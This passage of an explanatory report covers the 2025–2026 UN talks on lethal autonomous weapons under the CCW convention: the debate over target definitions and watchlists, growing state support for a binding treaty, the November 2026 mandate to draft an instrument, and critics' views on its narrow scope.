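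Armenia's delegate welcomed the safeguards on bias and the legal reviews that remained in the revised text. In its comments on the draft, Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to keep the wording on bias and extend the prohibitions to weapons that target people. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final text did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

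The adopted definition leaves the same uncertainty about watchlists as the American directive. Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the phrase "specific group of targets", according to a United Nations transcript. It means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular enemy formation. If people only define a category and the machine selects targets within it, the weapon still counts as autonomous. A list of 300 named men does not clearly fit either description, because humans chose the names but the machine identifies who in the street bears them. If governments treated the list as a specific group, a weapon that finds its targets by face could fall outside rules written largely with such weapons in mind.

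Support for a treaty grew during the talks. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During the convention's review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number at 98. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its members.

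Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the call for a binding protocol, but the United States and Russia were among those opposed, and under the consensus rule the support was not enough. On 21 November the conference instead told the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Only after that will governments decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". Ziegler (2026) described the outcome less favourably in the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots objected that the decision would delay a ban on anti-personnel systems.

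The Swiss description is fair in that the group must now draft an instrument, whereas before it had to formulate elements of one. But states still disagree about the instrument's legal force. Türkiye said in September that it would join the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, and that the work should not serve as a step towards a binding treaty.

Even a binding treaty might leave out much of the AI that armies already use to choose targets. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the agenda was "very narrow" because it did not cover systems that propose targets for people to approve. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a system like Lavender, however little time its users spent on each name.

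States that want a ban could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997. Stop Killer Robots considers the choice of forum less important than starting negotiations. Such a treaty could not bind the United States or Russia without their consent, though it might discourage companies in member countries from building the weapons. Most countries joined the landmine treaty, but in 2025 five of Russia's neighbours decided to leave because they feared an invasion.
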